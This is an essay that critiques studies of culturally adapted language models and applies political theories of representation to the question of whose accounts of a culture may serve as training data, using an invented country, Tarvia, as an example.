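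Ideally, the Turkish adapter would do best on the Turkish test and the Greek adapter on the Greek one. To measure this, Adilazuarda and colleagues introduce a score for cultural distinctiveness, C-DIST. If *M*(*i*, *j*) is the F1 score of the adapter for culture *i* on the test for culture *j*, and there are *n* cultures, then

C-DIST = (1/*n*) Σ*ᵢ* [*M*(*i*, *i*) / max*ⱼ* *M*(*j*, *i*)].

The measure is the score of each culture's own adapter divided by the best score any adapter got on that culture's test, averaged across cultures. Here is an invented example with Tarvia and its neighbour Norvia.

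| | Tarvian test | Norvian test |
|---|---|---|
| Tarvian adapter | 40 | 50 |
| Norvian adapter | 32 | 45 |

The Tarvian adapter scores highest on its own test, so its ratio is 40/40 = 1. The Norvian adapter's ratio on its own test is 45/50 = 0.90, so C-DIST is 0.95. This score is high even though the Tarvian adapter wins both tests and there is no reason to use the Norvian one.

If a mistake in the code loads the Tarvian adapter twice, both rows contain the scores 40 and 50, and C-DIST is ½ × (40/40 + 50/50) = 1.0, the highest possible value, for two identical adapters. Although a score below 1 shows that another culture's adapter did better somewhere, a score of 1 does not show that the adapters differ.

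These are the scores for the real adapters.

| Training text | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Wikipedia | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| NormAd | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Survey and NormAd | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Adilazuarda and colleagues write that adding Wikipedia and NormAd to the survey data consistently improves C-DIST. The table supports this only for NormAd, which raised the score in all three models. Wikipedia raised it in Llama but lowered it in Gemma and Qwen. Adding both left Llama's score unchanged and put the scores for Gemma and Qwen well below those for survey data alone, which is odd if each source makes the adapters more distinct.

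The largest gain was Llama's rise from 0.76 to 0.89. The appendix gives the ten-by-ten grids for this result, with each score shown as a share of the best score on that test, so readers can compare each culture's own adapter with the other nine.

| Llama adapters | Survey | Survey and NormAd |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on which the culture's own adapter came first | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Average share of the best score, own adapter | 0.76 | 0.89 |
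| Average share of the best score, other nine adapters | 0.72 | 0.81 |

If each test's winner were drawn at random from the ten adapters, one culture in ten would win its own test on average, so neither result in the first row is impressive. With survey data alone, the Spanish adapter came first on eight of the ten tests, including the Arabic, Bengali and German ones. Adding NormAd ended its dominance and brought the adapters' scores closer together. About two thirds of the rise in C-DIST therefore also appears in the scores of adapters for the wrong culture. The remaining third may be real, since the advantage of a culture's own adapter grew from 0.04 to 0.08, but that is a small change from one training run on ten tests.

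The adapters also did little to help the models recognise offensive language. Without an adapter, Gemma scored 40.4 and Qwen 49.1, slightly higher than with any of the six mixtures. Llama improved from 30.0 to 40.9 with survey data and NormAd, partly because the share of its answers that were unusable fell from 21% to 9%.

### Format, length and author

The general-knowledge test shows how much the form of a training text can matter. After training on NormAd alone, Llama gave unusable answers to 72% of the exam questions and Gemma to 83%, and their scores fell to 20 and 8. Adding the survey data eliminated the unusable answers and raised the scores to 50 and 55, so the models had not lost the knowledge that the exam tested.

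The likely reason is a difference in format. The survey examples and the test questions both have one heading for the question and another for the answer. NormAd's training template has no heading for an answer, so adapters trained only on NormAd were tested in a format they had not been trained on.

Comparing sources in this experiment therefore also means comparing templates, subjects and lengths, because the sources differ in all three. NormAd, for example, supplied much more text than Wikipedia. Outsiders also contributed heavily to both the encyclopedia articles and the etiquette guide behind NormAd, so a better result for one of them would not show how well insiders' accounts work. The survey answers come from people in the countries concerned, but replacing them with Wikipedia changes the author, the format and the subject at once.

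### Whose facts models repeat

Models also learn about cultures during pretraining, from far more text than any adapter is trained on. Nobody can rerun pretraining on text by different authors, so researchers examine what the finished models write. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models about 155 topics, including 10 to 13 historical events and public figures from each of 12 countries. They put every topic into 200 requests, such as one for an essay, and split the answers into 70 million claims. A program then grouped the claims that meant the same thing.

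To measure the variety of a model's claims about a topic, they used a formula from ecology, where it measures the variety of species. If *pᵢ* is the share of claims in group *i*, the diversity is

*D* = exp(−Σ*ᵢ* *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*).

If a model makes four claims about Tarvia's first president equally often, *D* is 4. If it makes one of those claims 85% of the time and the other three 5% of the time each, *D* falls to 1.8 because the model mostly repeats one claim.

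For eight of the countries, Wright and colleagues used InfoGap to match the models' claims to the English and local-language Wikipedia articles on each topic. They then calculated *D* separately for the claims that matched each article. Claims that matched the English articles were significantly more varied than those that matched the local-language articles for five countries, and the difference was not significant for the other three.

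The result fits the idea that models repeat what has been written in English, but other factors also favoured English. The requests were in English, Wright and colleagues chose only topics with a reasonably good English article, and a longer article contains more claims to match. A match also doesn't prove that a model learned the claim from Wikipedia, or that an outsider wrote it. The topics were subjects such as politicians and revolutions, so the study provides little evidence of what models learn about manners or family life.

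Wright and colleagues also let the models read web pages before answering. This made their claims more varied, and the improvement was larger for countries about which a web search run from the United States had found more varied claims (correlation 0.73). Here the available text affects the answers, although the study again didn't record who wrote the pages.

### Facts found only in a local edition

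Pei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Asymmetry Across Language Varieties*, studied the opposite case, facts that the larger Wikipedia edition leaves out. They compared the opening sections of articles in Cantonese and Mandarin, and in Bavarian and German. For each pair, an annotator wrote questions about facts that appeared only in the smaller edition's opening section, which produced 294 questions from Cantonese Wikipedia and 178 from Bavarian. Many Bavarian pages were unusable because more than half of those inspected were close to direct translations of the German ones.

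Six models then answered the questions in Mandarin or German, with and without a text to read. The ranges run from the worst model to the best.

| Text supplied with the question | Cantonese facts, correct | Bavarian facts, correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8–20% | 12–24% |
| Opening of the Mandarin or German article | 10–33% | 12–27% |
| Opening of the Cantonese or Bavarian article | 69–89% | 60–81% |

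One question was about the Hiatamadl, an Alpine folk dance named after a song about a shepherd girl. With no text to read, one of the better models confidently answered that the name was Viennese dialect for "here we dance", an invention that would have misled a developer relying on the model's memory. Given the German article, it answered that the dancers were "hill girls". It answered correctly only when given the Bavarian text.

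These models could evidently use a local account when given one and rarely knew its contents otherwise, but this doesn't establish that they neglect local knowledge in particular. Fewer than two in five of the articles were about the region where people speak the language, and the others covered topics such as Japanese footballers and the Doppler effect. Questions from the regional articles were no harder than the rest. About a third of the Cantonese facts and 44% of the Bavarian ones also appeared further down in the Mandarin or German article. The test lacked a control set of equally obscure facts found only in the larger edition. If models failed on those just as often, obscurity would explain the result, regardless of language or authorship.

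The reason may not matter much in practice, because a developer who needs a model to know something this obscure will have to supply the text, either in training or with the question.

### What people and models consider important

A model can get the facts about a culture right and still emphasize the wrong things. *Cultural Authenticity* (van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) compares what people consider important in their own culture with what models mention about it. People in nine countries answered an open survey question about which "artifacts, practices or other attributes" of their culture they thought most important. A language model sorted their answers into 11 categories such as cuisine, customs and sports, with a remainder for anything else.

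GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku each wrote 425 texts about every country in response to 85 prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro then recorded which categories each text mentioned, including its own texts. Van Liemt and colleagues compared the resulting percentages for each country with those from local people. For GPT-4o and Claude, the match with local people's priorities was worse for countries culturally more distant from the United States. Gemini showed no such trend.

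They also report that the three models make nearly the same errors, with correlations of about 0.97, and take this as evidence of a shared bias towards the exotic things that tourists notice. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because each error is the model's percentage minus the survey's, so all three errors contain the same survey figure. On average, 45% of the labels on people's answers were for architecture and physical spaces. If three models spread their answers fairly evenly across topics and gave architecture 10%, 12% and 9%, their errors would be −35, −33 and −36 points. These are almost identical, even if the models emphasised completely different things.

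The tourist explanation also fits poorly with what people said. Buildings and places, such as temples and the Berlin Wall, are what a tourist would photograph, yet local people mentioned them three times as often as customs, the next most common category. Values and beliefs accounted for only 7%. These figures are evidence against assuming that insiders will always talk about deep values while outsiders admire the monuments.

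The remaining difference is that the models' descriptions mentioned a little of everything, while people named a few things. Part of this comes from the method. Survey respondents typed a phrase or a sentence, while the models wrote long texts, and each text counted once for every category it touched, however briefly. A fairer test would ask a model the survey question and limit its answer to the same length. Even that test would not show whose writing the model's priorities came from.

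### How much cultural text each stage holds

An insider's account added in fine-tuning competes with whatever the model learned earlier. Sahu and colleagues found cultural content in 65% of a pretraining set but under 1% of a reasoning set, which gives an idea of the imbalance.

These percentages depend on a judgment that people find difficult. Sahu and colleagues had three people per language tag a sample by type of cultural content, and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean. Agreement on which place a text concerned was much higher in most languages, up to 0.94. The difference between the instruction set (12%) and the rated answers (18%) could therefore depend on who does the tagging, but the drop from 65% to under 1% is too large to explain that way.

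The tags record what a text is about, so an American's blog post on Tarvian weddings and a Tarvian's diary are tagged the same way. There is one hint that authorship affects how much cultural content a dataset contains. Aya, a set of prompts written by a multilingual community of volunteers, had cultural content in 68% of its examples, compared with 12% in the ordinary instruction set. But the two sets had different purposes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of authorship.

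In the same study, Sahu and colleagues ran a training experiment that bears more closely on provenance. They trained a small model twice on the same instruction data, once with labels on the examples for type of cultural content, place, language, subject and task, and once without. The labelled version scored 73.4% on NormAd's questions, compared with 65.4% for the unlabelled one. It also did better on a test of social bias, but slightly worse on one of everyday cultural knowledge. When they trained an already finished model on only the culturally tagged examples, its NormAd score rose by just 0.2 points and its mathematics score fell by five.

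The underlying examples were identical, so the eight-point difference must come from the labels. We don't know which labels mattered, and none of them identified the author. Still, adding a label such as "written by a resident" or "written for foreign visitors" would take little work, and the result suggests that a model might learn to tell such accounts apart.

### When English gives better cultural answers

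Contrary to their expectations, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs as Cultural Archives* that models did not describe a culture best in its own language. They had GPT-4o describe daily life in several countries as chains of actions, once in English and once in the local language. In one chain, someone in Indonesia who wants breakfast looks for chicken soup and then orders it from a street stall. Two native speakers per country judged whether each step was correct and specific to the country, and whether the chains made sense. The table gives the share of approvals, with English first.

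| Country | Specific to the country | Correct | Chain makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 81% / 59% | 87% / 85% | 70% / 60% |
| Egypt | 57% / 13% | 89% / 83% | 96% / 90% |
| Japan | 73% / 56% | 88% / 83% | 43% / 64% |
| Indonesia | 40% / 42% | 81% / 71% | 72% / 74% |

The English versions did better on correctness in all four countries. On coherence, English did better in two countries and the local language in the other two, with a wide margin for Japanese in Japan, although Tonga and colleagues also call the English versions more coherent.

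The Egyptian figure of 13% may have more to do with intended readers than with knowledge. English descriptions of Egypt are usually meant for people who don't live there, so they focus on what is different. Arabic descriptions have less need to point out what makes breakfast Egyptian. If GPT-4o has learned this pattern, its English answers will look more cultural to a judge who has to decide whether something is specific to Egypt. This is a guess, but it would mean that GPT-4o's English answers favor the distinctive as the Cultural Atlas does, though without an editor choosing what to include.

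When Tonga and colleagues gave the extracted statements to smaller models as an aid, the local-language statements were slightly more useful than the English ones. On multiple-choice questions about Arab culture, Arabic statements raised accuracy by 0.4 points on average, while English ones lowered it by 0.7. For Indonesia, local-language statements raised accuracy by 1.0 points and English ones by 0.8.

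A model may also do better in English simply because it reads English better. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to subtract that effect for about 80 models and 13 languages. They asked cultural questions in English and in the local language, and did the same with questions that need no cultural knowledge. For each model, they then calculated

knowledge gap = gap on cultural questions − gap on other questions,

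where a gap is the model's ability in the local language minus its ability in English. Ability is on a logarithmic scale that allows for how hard the questions are. For Telugu and Nepali, the average gap was −1.22 on the other questions, meaning that the odds of a right answer were about 30% of those in English. On cultural questions it was only −0.27, or 76% of the odds in English. The knowledge gap is −0.27 − (−1.22) = 0.95 in favour of the local languages, even though the models still did better in English.

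Zhang and colleagues found a knowledge gap in favour of the local language in 98% of the model-language pairs they report. The strongest models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered most cultural questions better in the local language without any correction.

The correction has a weakness because the cultural questions were written in the local languages and translated into English, while the others were written in English and translated into the local languages. Translation can make a question less clear, and a model may have seen the original version of a published test during training. Either effect would raise scores in the local language on cultural questions and in English on the rest, which would by itself produce a positive knowledge gap. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers check the English versions and discard poor ones, which reduces the translation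 problem but not the problem of models having seen the originals. New questions, half of them written first in each language, would settle whether these effects explain the gap.

Someone choosing training text can't tell from the language of a good answer where its author is from, because a Tarvian can write in English and a Tarvian edition can be a translation of a text written in Leeds.

### The experiment still to be done

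To test the author's influence, a researcher would keep everything else about the text the same. Suppose she recruits 20 people who grew up in Tarvia and still live there, and 20 well-informed outsiders, such as guidebook writers and foreign scholars. Both groups help draw up a list of 100 customs, because a list by outsiders alone would reflect their idea of what is interesting. Each person then describes every custom in about 120 words under the same headings.

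Half of each group writes for foreign visitors and half for young Tarvians setting up their first home. A Tarvian writing for tourists may also favour what is distinctive, so without this split she could not tell whether the accounts differed because of who wrote them or whom they were written for.

Language can also distort the comparison if the insiders write in Tarvian and only their texts are translated, because any quality lost in translation will count against them. She can have every text translated into the other language, then train one set of adapters on the English versions and another on the Tarvian versions. An advantage that appears in both sets is unlikely to come from the translation.

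The main comparison should match the two groups' texts in format and length, which is easy, but leave their content unchanged. An editor who removed every fact that only one group mentioned would remove the grandmother's reason for refusing tea, which may be what makes the insiders' text better. In a second comparison, she could train only on the facts that both groups report, each in its own wording. If the difference between the adapters disappears, it came from the choice of facts, and if it remains, it came from the framing.

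Before training, she should test the model on all 100 customs. Its existing training data will already cover the famous ones, probably through outsiders' accounts, and a few thousand more words may not change its answers. The new text is more likely to have a measurable effect on customs that are rarely described. She should also train each adapter several times with different random starting points, and include one trained on the customs of another country. If that adapter does equally well on the Tarvian test, the gain comes from practice with the format.

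The test would use situations that none of the texts describe, such as a guest who refuses tea in a café or one who can't have sugar. A few hundred other Tarvians of different ages and regions would judge these situations, and she would keep the full spread of their answers. The adapter is meant to respect Tarvians' values, so their judgment is the right standard for what is acceptable, even if they favour a Tarvian text. To check claims about what people actually do, she can send someone to count how often they do it.

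These invented figures show how the result might look. Of 400 situations on which most judges agree, the insiders' adapter matches the judges in 288 (72%) and the outsiders' in 272 (68%). In 60 situations only one adapter matches them, the insiders' in 38 and the outsiders' in 22. If authorship made no difference, those 60 should split about evenly. The standard test gives (38 − 22)/√60 = 2.07, and a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in 25.

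That would still be weak evidence, because it treats the 400 situations as the sample when the question is about authors. One gifted writer among the insiders could produce the whole difference. She should split the insiders at random into two teams of ten, train an adapter on each team's work and measure how much the two adapters differ, then do the same with the outsiders. She can attribute the difference to whether the authors are insiders or outsiders only if the two groups differ clearly more than the two teams of insiders do.

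An easier version of the test could use existing text. A developer could train the missing Portuguese adapter on "Culture of Brazil" and have Brazilians compare it with the one trained on Portugal. This would at least measure the damage from describing the wrong country. To test the effect of authorship more directly, the developer could compare the English article on a culture with a translation of the local edition's article, after checking the page histories to confirm that different people wrote them.

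## Judging whether an account may stand for a culture

The Tarvian experiment could show that text by insiders makes a model agree with Tarvians more often, but not whether anyone was entitled to write on the Tarvians' behalf. Political theorists have argued about this kind of entitlement for centuries, mostly with regard to parliaments, and much of their work also applies when a developer uses a text in place of a people.

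### What it takes to represent somebody

Suppose Tarvia's tea growers have a dispute with the trade ministry, and Mira appears for them at the hearing. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several things we might mean by calling Mira their representative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Political Representation* lists the standards that go with these meanings.

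The growers may have elected Mira, which authorizes her. They may be able to dismiss her or make her explain herself, which makes her accountable. She may grow tea herself and so resemble them, which theorists call descriptive representation. They may accept her as standing for them, much as people accept a flag. Or she may act for them by getting them a better price.

A person can have one of these without the others. A lawyer from the capital who has never picked a leaf could win the case with the growers' full authority. A grower whom the ministry chose from a crowd resembles the other growers but has no authority from them. Pitkin was sceptical of resemblance because she thought people should choose representatives for what they do, and nobody can hold Mira to account for what she is.

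*The Representative Claim* (Saward, 2006) treats representation as a claim that people make, rather than a fact that an election produces. On this view, it makes more sense to ask whether a text represents anyone, even though a text can't negotiate on their behalf. Someone claims to an audience that a subject stands for an object, and the audience can accept or reject the claim. The object is a picture of the people concerned. Saward calls the people themselves, who may be quite different from the picture, the referent.

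When a developer trains a Tarvian adapter on "Culture of Tarvia", the article is the subject, Tarvian life as the article depicts it is the object, and several million Tarvians are the referent. The developer makes the claim. The article's editors only set out to describe the country, and probably none of them has heard of the adapter.

A lot depends on who the audience is. Wilker, in *Normative Perspectives on Audience-Based Evaluation of Representation*, points out that Saward's audience can be either the group being represented or the decision-makers. If the developer's customers are happy with the adapter, the claim has succeeded with an audience that may include no Tarvians. In later work, Saward asked for acceptance by the appropriate constituency, under reasonable conditions for judging.

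An audience can also make someone a representative against their will. An Aboriginal civil servant in Australia, identified as Jay, kept telling his colleagues to ask Aboriginal people themselves. They still took whatever he said in meetings as the Indigenous perspective, and he eventually put on a blank face when they called on him. In *Representation and Epistemic Violence*, Townsend and Lupin (2021) use his case to distinguish speaking as a member of a group from speaking for it. Speaking as a member means expressing a perspective that comes with membership, while speaking for the group means that one person's words count as the group's own and commit it.

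The informant who remembers her grandmother's tea is describing her own experience as a Tarvian. Labeling her memory "the Tarvian answer" in a dataset makes her a spokesperson for Tarvians, which she never agreed to be.

### Statistical and political representativeness

People also call a sample "representative" when it matches a population, whether or not anyone in it has the right to speak for that population. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces how the two senses became entangled.

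From the 1860s, the US Department of Agriculture relied for its crop statistics on volunteer farmers to estimate the harvest in their neighbourhood, and it valued them for having better judgment than the farmers around them. By the 1920s the estimates had proved unreliable, partly because neighbours misled the volunteers. The department then asked farmers to report only on their own farms, so it began to matter whether those farms were typical.

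Probability sampling eventually solved that problem, but it ended the department's long relationships with its reporters. Chasalow and Levy quote a description of this change, "Representativity had replaced participation." Officials now picked farmers at random and used their answers to plan the government's own programmes.

A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen Tarvians would estimate the share who refuse the first glass to within about three percentage points, 19 times out of 20. But the people surveyed would have no say in how the adapter uses the estimate. An elected Tarvian council could approve or reject an account on everyone's behalf, though its members might all be over sixty and not know what students do.

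George Gallup blurred the difference between consulting people and letting them decide when he promoted his opinion polls in the 1930s and 1940s as "sampling referenda" that restored the voice of the common man. The polls informed businesses, newspapers and parties, which then made their own decisions. Chasalow and Levy see the same risk in machine learning, where a developer can consult a diverse group of people and call the process representative, but give them no power over the result. Critics call this "participation-washing".

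### Accuracy as the only standard

One answer is that it doesn't matter who wrote an account as long as it is true. If Tarvians refuse the first glass, a sentence saying so is correct even if somebody in Leeds wrote it. A traveller who wants to avoid offending her host needs that sentence to be true, whoever wrote it.

Insiders may also have reasons to leave out the truth. While the far-right administrators ran Croatian Wikipedia, a foreign historian would have been a better guide to the crimes of the Ustasha. Or suppose that Tarvian employers dismiss gay staff, so a gay Tarvian can't safely publish an account of how he and his friends live, but a foreign researcher can. The philosopher Wendy Salkin writes that an outsider may speak for a group when its members can't safely speak for themselves, when a forum excludes them, or when they ask for an outsider. An assessor who rejected the researcher's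 work because she was foreign would help the employers.

Accuracy is not enough as a standard, because an author must also choose which true sentences to include. In 1929 Robert and Helen Lynd published *Middletown*, a study of Muncie, Indiana, that many Americans read as a portrait of their country. The Lynds wanted a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life". They also wanted one with few Black and foreign-born residents, and admitted that this was unusual in an industrial city. Muncie's Black population was growing, but the Lynds left it out of their results. They asked schoolchildren whether the white race was the best on earth and published a table that may be correct in every number but excludes the Black pupils' answers.

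Every account of a culture omits something, and somebody has to decide which omissions matter. A stricter standard of accuracy would have caught the absence of Muncie's Black residents from *Middletown*, because that omission is so large, but accuracy can't settle every case. Chasalow and Levy recall a story by Jorge Luis Borges about a group that tries to assemble a congress to represent all of humanity. One member might represent cattlemen, but also Uruguayans, men with red beards and people sitting in armchairs. The group can't learn from observation which of these categories deserves a seat. Whether region, religion or caste deserves a paragraph in "Culture of Tarvia" is the same sort of decision, and it affects Tarvians more than it affects the people who usually make it.

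### Members as the authors

Many writers from colonised peoples have concluded that members of a culture should decide for themselves which accounts may stand for it. Lenore Keeshig, in *Stop Stealing Native Stories*, criticises a Canadian film about Native children because Native people had no creative part in making it. The producers heard from them only through cultural consultants, whose details made the film seem authentic while other people decided the story. In a dataset, such consultants would supply or check information but never write the accounts.

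Outsiders' accounts can also take up space that insiders need. In 1988, at a feminist book fair in Montreal, Native Canadian writers asked Anne Cameron, a white novelist who had been writing about Native women in the first person, to "move over". She agreed. The philosopher Linda Alcoff (1991) uses the case in *The Problem of Speaking for Others* to ask whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged.

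Alcoff compares it with a speech from the following year, in which President Bush declared that the voice of the Panamanian people had spoken against Manuel Noriega, who had overturned an election. Bush may well have been right about what Panamanians wanted, but he then planned an invasion. Alcoff wants speakers to consider how their words will affect the people concerned. She doesn't conclude that people should only speak for themselves, since that would abandon those who can't make themselves heard.

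Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, answers her title with "a contingent yes". A representative who belongs to the group helps most where the group distrusts outsiders and where its interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that nobody has fully put them into words yet. Shared membership also helps where others have long doubted the group's ability to govern, or where past discrimination has left institutions with little legitimacy. Mansbridge thinks shared membership most justifies some loss in other values in these contexts.

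Mansbridge's points about trust and unspoken interests in legislatures also apply to cultural data. People tell more to someone they trust, and an author who grew up with the tea custom may mention a reason for it that no questionnaire asks about. A careful foreigner could probably describe Tarvian railway etiquette well enough, but if she wrote about the marriage customs of a minority whose children the state once took away, her name on the text could be enough to make people refuse to talk.

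A rule that a culture's members must write the account of it needs a way to decide who is a member. Gupta and Ferguson (1992), in *Beyond Culture*, object to assigning each culture to a place, since Khmer refugees in the United States take Khmer culture with them in complicated ways and people within one locality also differ. Kirin Narayan, in *How Native Is a "Native" Anthropologist?*, questions the division of anthropologists into natives and foreigners. A professor from the Tarvian capital may know less about a mountain village than a foreigner who has lived there for ten years.

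Worse, the rule can strengthen insiders who silence other insiders. The Croatian administrators would have passed it easily. The political theorist Iris Marion Young gives a less overt example, in which a Latino representative unintentionally speaks for straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones.

Supporters of the rule can answer by asking for members who share the relevant experience, so that a widow writes about the customs for widows. This is an improvement, but it replaces the simple line between insiders and outsiders with degrees of membership. Supporters should also avoid claiming that only members can understand a culture. As Salkin argues, if that were true, no member could explain the culture to anyone else, and training a model on a member's account would be pointless.

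### A right to contest and correct

Another possibility is to let anyone write, as long as the people described can object and get the text changed. Then nobody has to certify who is Tarvian enough to write. The foreign researcher can publish what the employers would suppress, and gay Tarvians can tell her where she has misunderstood them.

The value of letting people object to an account depends on what happens to their objections. In later work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, Mansbridge separates accountability through punishment, such as voting someone out, from accountability in the older sense of explaining one's reasons. The explanation can be one-way, as when a court publishes an opinion, or two-way, with both sides asking and answering questions. A form that only thanks readers for their feedback provides neither. For a text about a culture, two-way explanation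 seems best, because an objector may have misread a sentence or the author may have misunderstood a custom, and they can only find out by talking to each other.

Anyone who can correct an account can also censor it. If Tarvia's government asks for the paragraph on gay employees to be removed, most Tarvians might support the request. Pitkin held that representatives must be responsive to people's wishes, but may go against them if they have a good explanation. By that standard, the government's objection deserves an answer, and perhaps a sentence in the text saying that officials dispute the claim, but it doesn't justify deleting a fact that the researcher has documented.

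An account is harder to judge when people never object to it. REDD+, a United Nations programme to protect forests, requires the participation of the communities that live in them. Townsend and Lupin describe how organisers in Nigeria invited a few villagers whom they considered typical and treated their attendance as consultation. In Uganda, NGOs divided the population into groups such as bricklayers and charcoal dealers and invited "representatives" who had no mandate from anyone. Most of the people affected did not attend, so their silence was not evidence that they agreed.

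A web page that accepts corrections has the same weakness. Five complaints a year from a country of nine million people aren't evidence that everybody else agrees, since most of them have never seen the page and many may not read its language. Defenders of this position can repair it by requiring somebody to seek out objections, which is more expensive but makes the position much more convincing. The corrections must also reach the copy that the model learns from, and the Atlas's corrections don't.

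### No single account

Uma Narayan's *Undoing the 'Package Picture' of Cultures* (2004) rejects the idea that there is one culture an account could get right, which judging by accuracy, membership or correction presupposes. She observes that feminists who had learned not to generalise about "all women" began to generalise about "Indian women" and "Muslim women" instead. They treated each group as homogeneous, although its members disagree about values, ways of life and politics.

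Powerful members of a culture have the most influence over which practices count as tradition. In the earlier *Essence of Culture and a Sense of History* (1998), Narayan discusses widow burning in India. Most Hindu communities did not practise it, but debates between British officials and Indian elites in the colonial period helped establish it as a central Indian tradition. She also notes that leaders complain of cultural loss selectively. They may welcome cars and television into a traditional way of life but condemn changes in what women do as a betrayal of it.

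Scholars often reinforce this by relying on the same leaders as informants. The historian of religions Bruce Lincoln, quoted on a University of Alabama page, writes that scholars mistake "the dominant fraction" of a group for the culture itself.

Suppose that in Tarvian homes the daughter-in-law pours the tea and doesn't sit with the guests. Older men call this harmony, but many women find it humiliating. A writer who says "Tarvians value harmony at the table" is siding with the older men, even if only trying to be polite.

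Taken literally, though, the ban on general accounts would also stop Narayan's allies from reporting that many Tarvian women resent the custom, because such a report has to describe the custom and generalise about women. If a developer threw out every account, the model would still not be neutral, because it would fall back on its pretraining, which tends to make models answer like Americans.

The political philosopher Alan Patten responds to the related charge that defenders of multiculturalism assume cultures are uniform and sharply bounded. He argues that people formed by the same institutions and practices can share a culture even if their beliefs differ. On this view, the old men and the daughters-in-law are equally Tarvian, and an account of their culture is incomplete if it omits their quarrel.

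Narayan's argument therefore doesn't rule out statements about how many people do something, where and when. For example, "In a 2025 survey, 70% of Tarvian adults said a guest should refuse the first glass, and 35% of those under 30 in the cities did" generalises without attributing one view to the whole nation. Its weakness is that the under-30s also disagree among themselves, as does any smaller group within them. One sensible point to stop dividing groups is when a further division would no longer change how anyone is treated.

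### Five tests

Besides checking that an account is true, an assessor can ask five questions about its standing.

The first question is who authorized the account, and for what. A Tarvian association that approved a text for a museum has not approved it for training a model. For most cultures, nobody could authorize an account on everyone's behalf, so the answer is usually "no one". Salkin holds that before treating someone as speaking for a group, an audience should have good reason to think that he knows enough, is willing and has the group's authorization. The audience should also have dealt with any standing reason against treating him this way. She concedes these conditions are hard to meet. A developer who can't meet them can at least call the data "an account of Tarvian customs by these people" instead of "Tarvian values".

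The assessor should then find out who can correct the account, whether anyone has to respond to their corrections, and whether those corrections will reach the training set.

Her third question is whom the authors resemble. The traits to compare depend on the subject. An author's religion, for example, matters for a text on funerals but hardly at all for one on football. She should ask the same question about selectors and question writers, since they decide what the authors write about.

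The fourth test is to have members read the account and see whether they recognise themselves in it. Suppose 200 Tarvians read it and say whether it describes how people like them live. Of these, 180 belong to the majority and 20 to a northern minority, roughly matching their shares of the population.

| Readers | Number | Said yes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 180 | 167 | 93% |
| Northern minority | 20 | 5 | 25% |
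| All | 200 | 172 | 86% |

Three quarters of the northerners do not see themselves in the text, so the 86% is less of a success than it looks. Twenty people are also too few to show what is wrong with the text. The assessor would do better to recruit 100 readers from each group. Chasalow and Levy note that some researchers also call data with equal numbers from each group "representative", even though it no longer matches the population, so she should state which kind she has.

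Recognition can also mislead because people may recognise themselves in a flattering picture. A Minnesota newspaper called *Middletown* "representative of millions of our population", and many readers felt that the book had captured them, but it described the kind of American the Lynds had gone looking for. The reactions of readers whom the account leaves out are often the most informative.

Finally, she should check whether disagreements among Tarvians survive into the training data. She can pick a few she knows of, such as the one over the daughter-in-law, and trace each from the source to the finished training examples. If both sides appear in the interviews but only one appears in the labels, she can look for the cause in the steps between them.

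Here are the tests applied to a typical Wikipedia article on a culture, a Cultural Atlas profile, a national value survey and a dataset that members of a community wrote themselves.

| Test | Wikipedia article | Cultural Atlas profile | Value survey | Community-written dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorized it? | Nobody in the culture | An Australian broadcaster | Respondents agreed only to answer questions | At most, the organisation that ran the project |
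| Who can correct it? | Anyone with a published source, if other editors allow it | Anyone can object, and the Atlas decides | Only the survey's own staff | Its writers, if they keep control of the text |
| Whom do its authors resemble? | Mostly unknown | Researchers in Australia, with informants from the culture | Respondents resemble the adult population, and question writers resemble other social scientists | Members with the time and skills to take part |
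| Do members recognise themselves? | Rarely tested | Some comment before publication | Respondents don't review the portrait | Unknown until members outside the project read it |
| Does dissent survive? | On the talk page, and in the article if someone has published it | Partly, since it mentions minorities but describes dominant practices | In the spread of answers, but not in an average | Only if the project keeps conflicting answers |

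Adding up passes and failures would give a meaningless score, because the tests protect people from different things. The survey does best on resemblance and dissent, yet its respondents have almost no power over how others interpret their answers. The Wikipedia article is the easiest to correct, but only for people who have a source to cite.

The community-written dataset has the most appealing name, but the name is little evidence that the dataset can stand for a culture. A project run by twelve graduates in the capital could fail every test that matters to a northern villager. But the dataset has an advantage over the other three, because its organisers can still change how they work in response to the tests.

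How much a failure matters depends on the use. A phrasebook app that tells visitors about the tea doesn't need anyone's authorization. A company that wants to sell the Tarvian government an assistant for schools, and advertises it as sharing Tarvian values, needs far more authorization. In *Contingent Yes Revisited*, Mansbridge (2023) similarly argues that effort should vary with the need for resemblance in each context.

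### When a description becomes a rule

Training makes these failures more serious because it removes most of what would let a reader notice them. A Wikipedia article has its edit history and other language editions, the Atlas has its warnings, and a survey report can show how many people disagreed. A model trained on any of these typically gives its user a confident paragraph without that information. A Tarvian who finds the paragraph wrong can't see who wrote the original or persuade them to change it.

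In *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, the philosopher Thomas Fossen distinguishes two kinds of representation: portraying something as something, as an article portrays Tarvians as hospitable, and acting for somebody, as Mira acts for the growers. An encyclopedia only portrays Tarvians, but an assistant that uses the portrait to decide what a Tarvian user would want starts to act in her place. Somebody should ask about authorization at that point, but usually nobody does, because the text hasn't changed.

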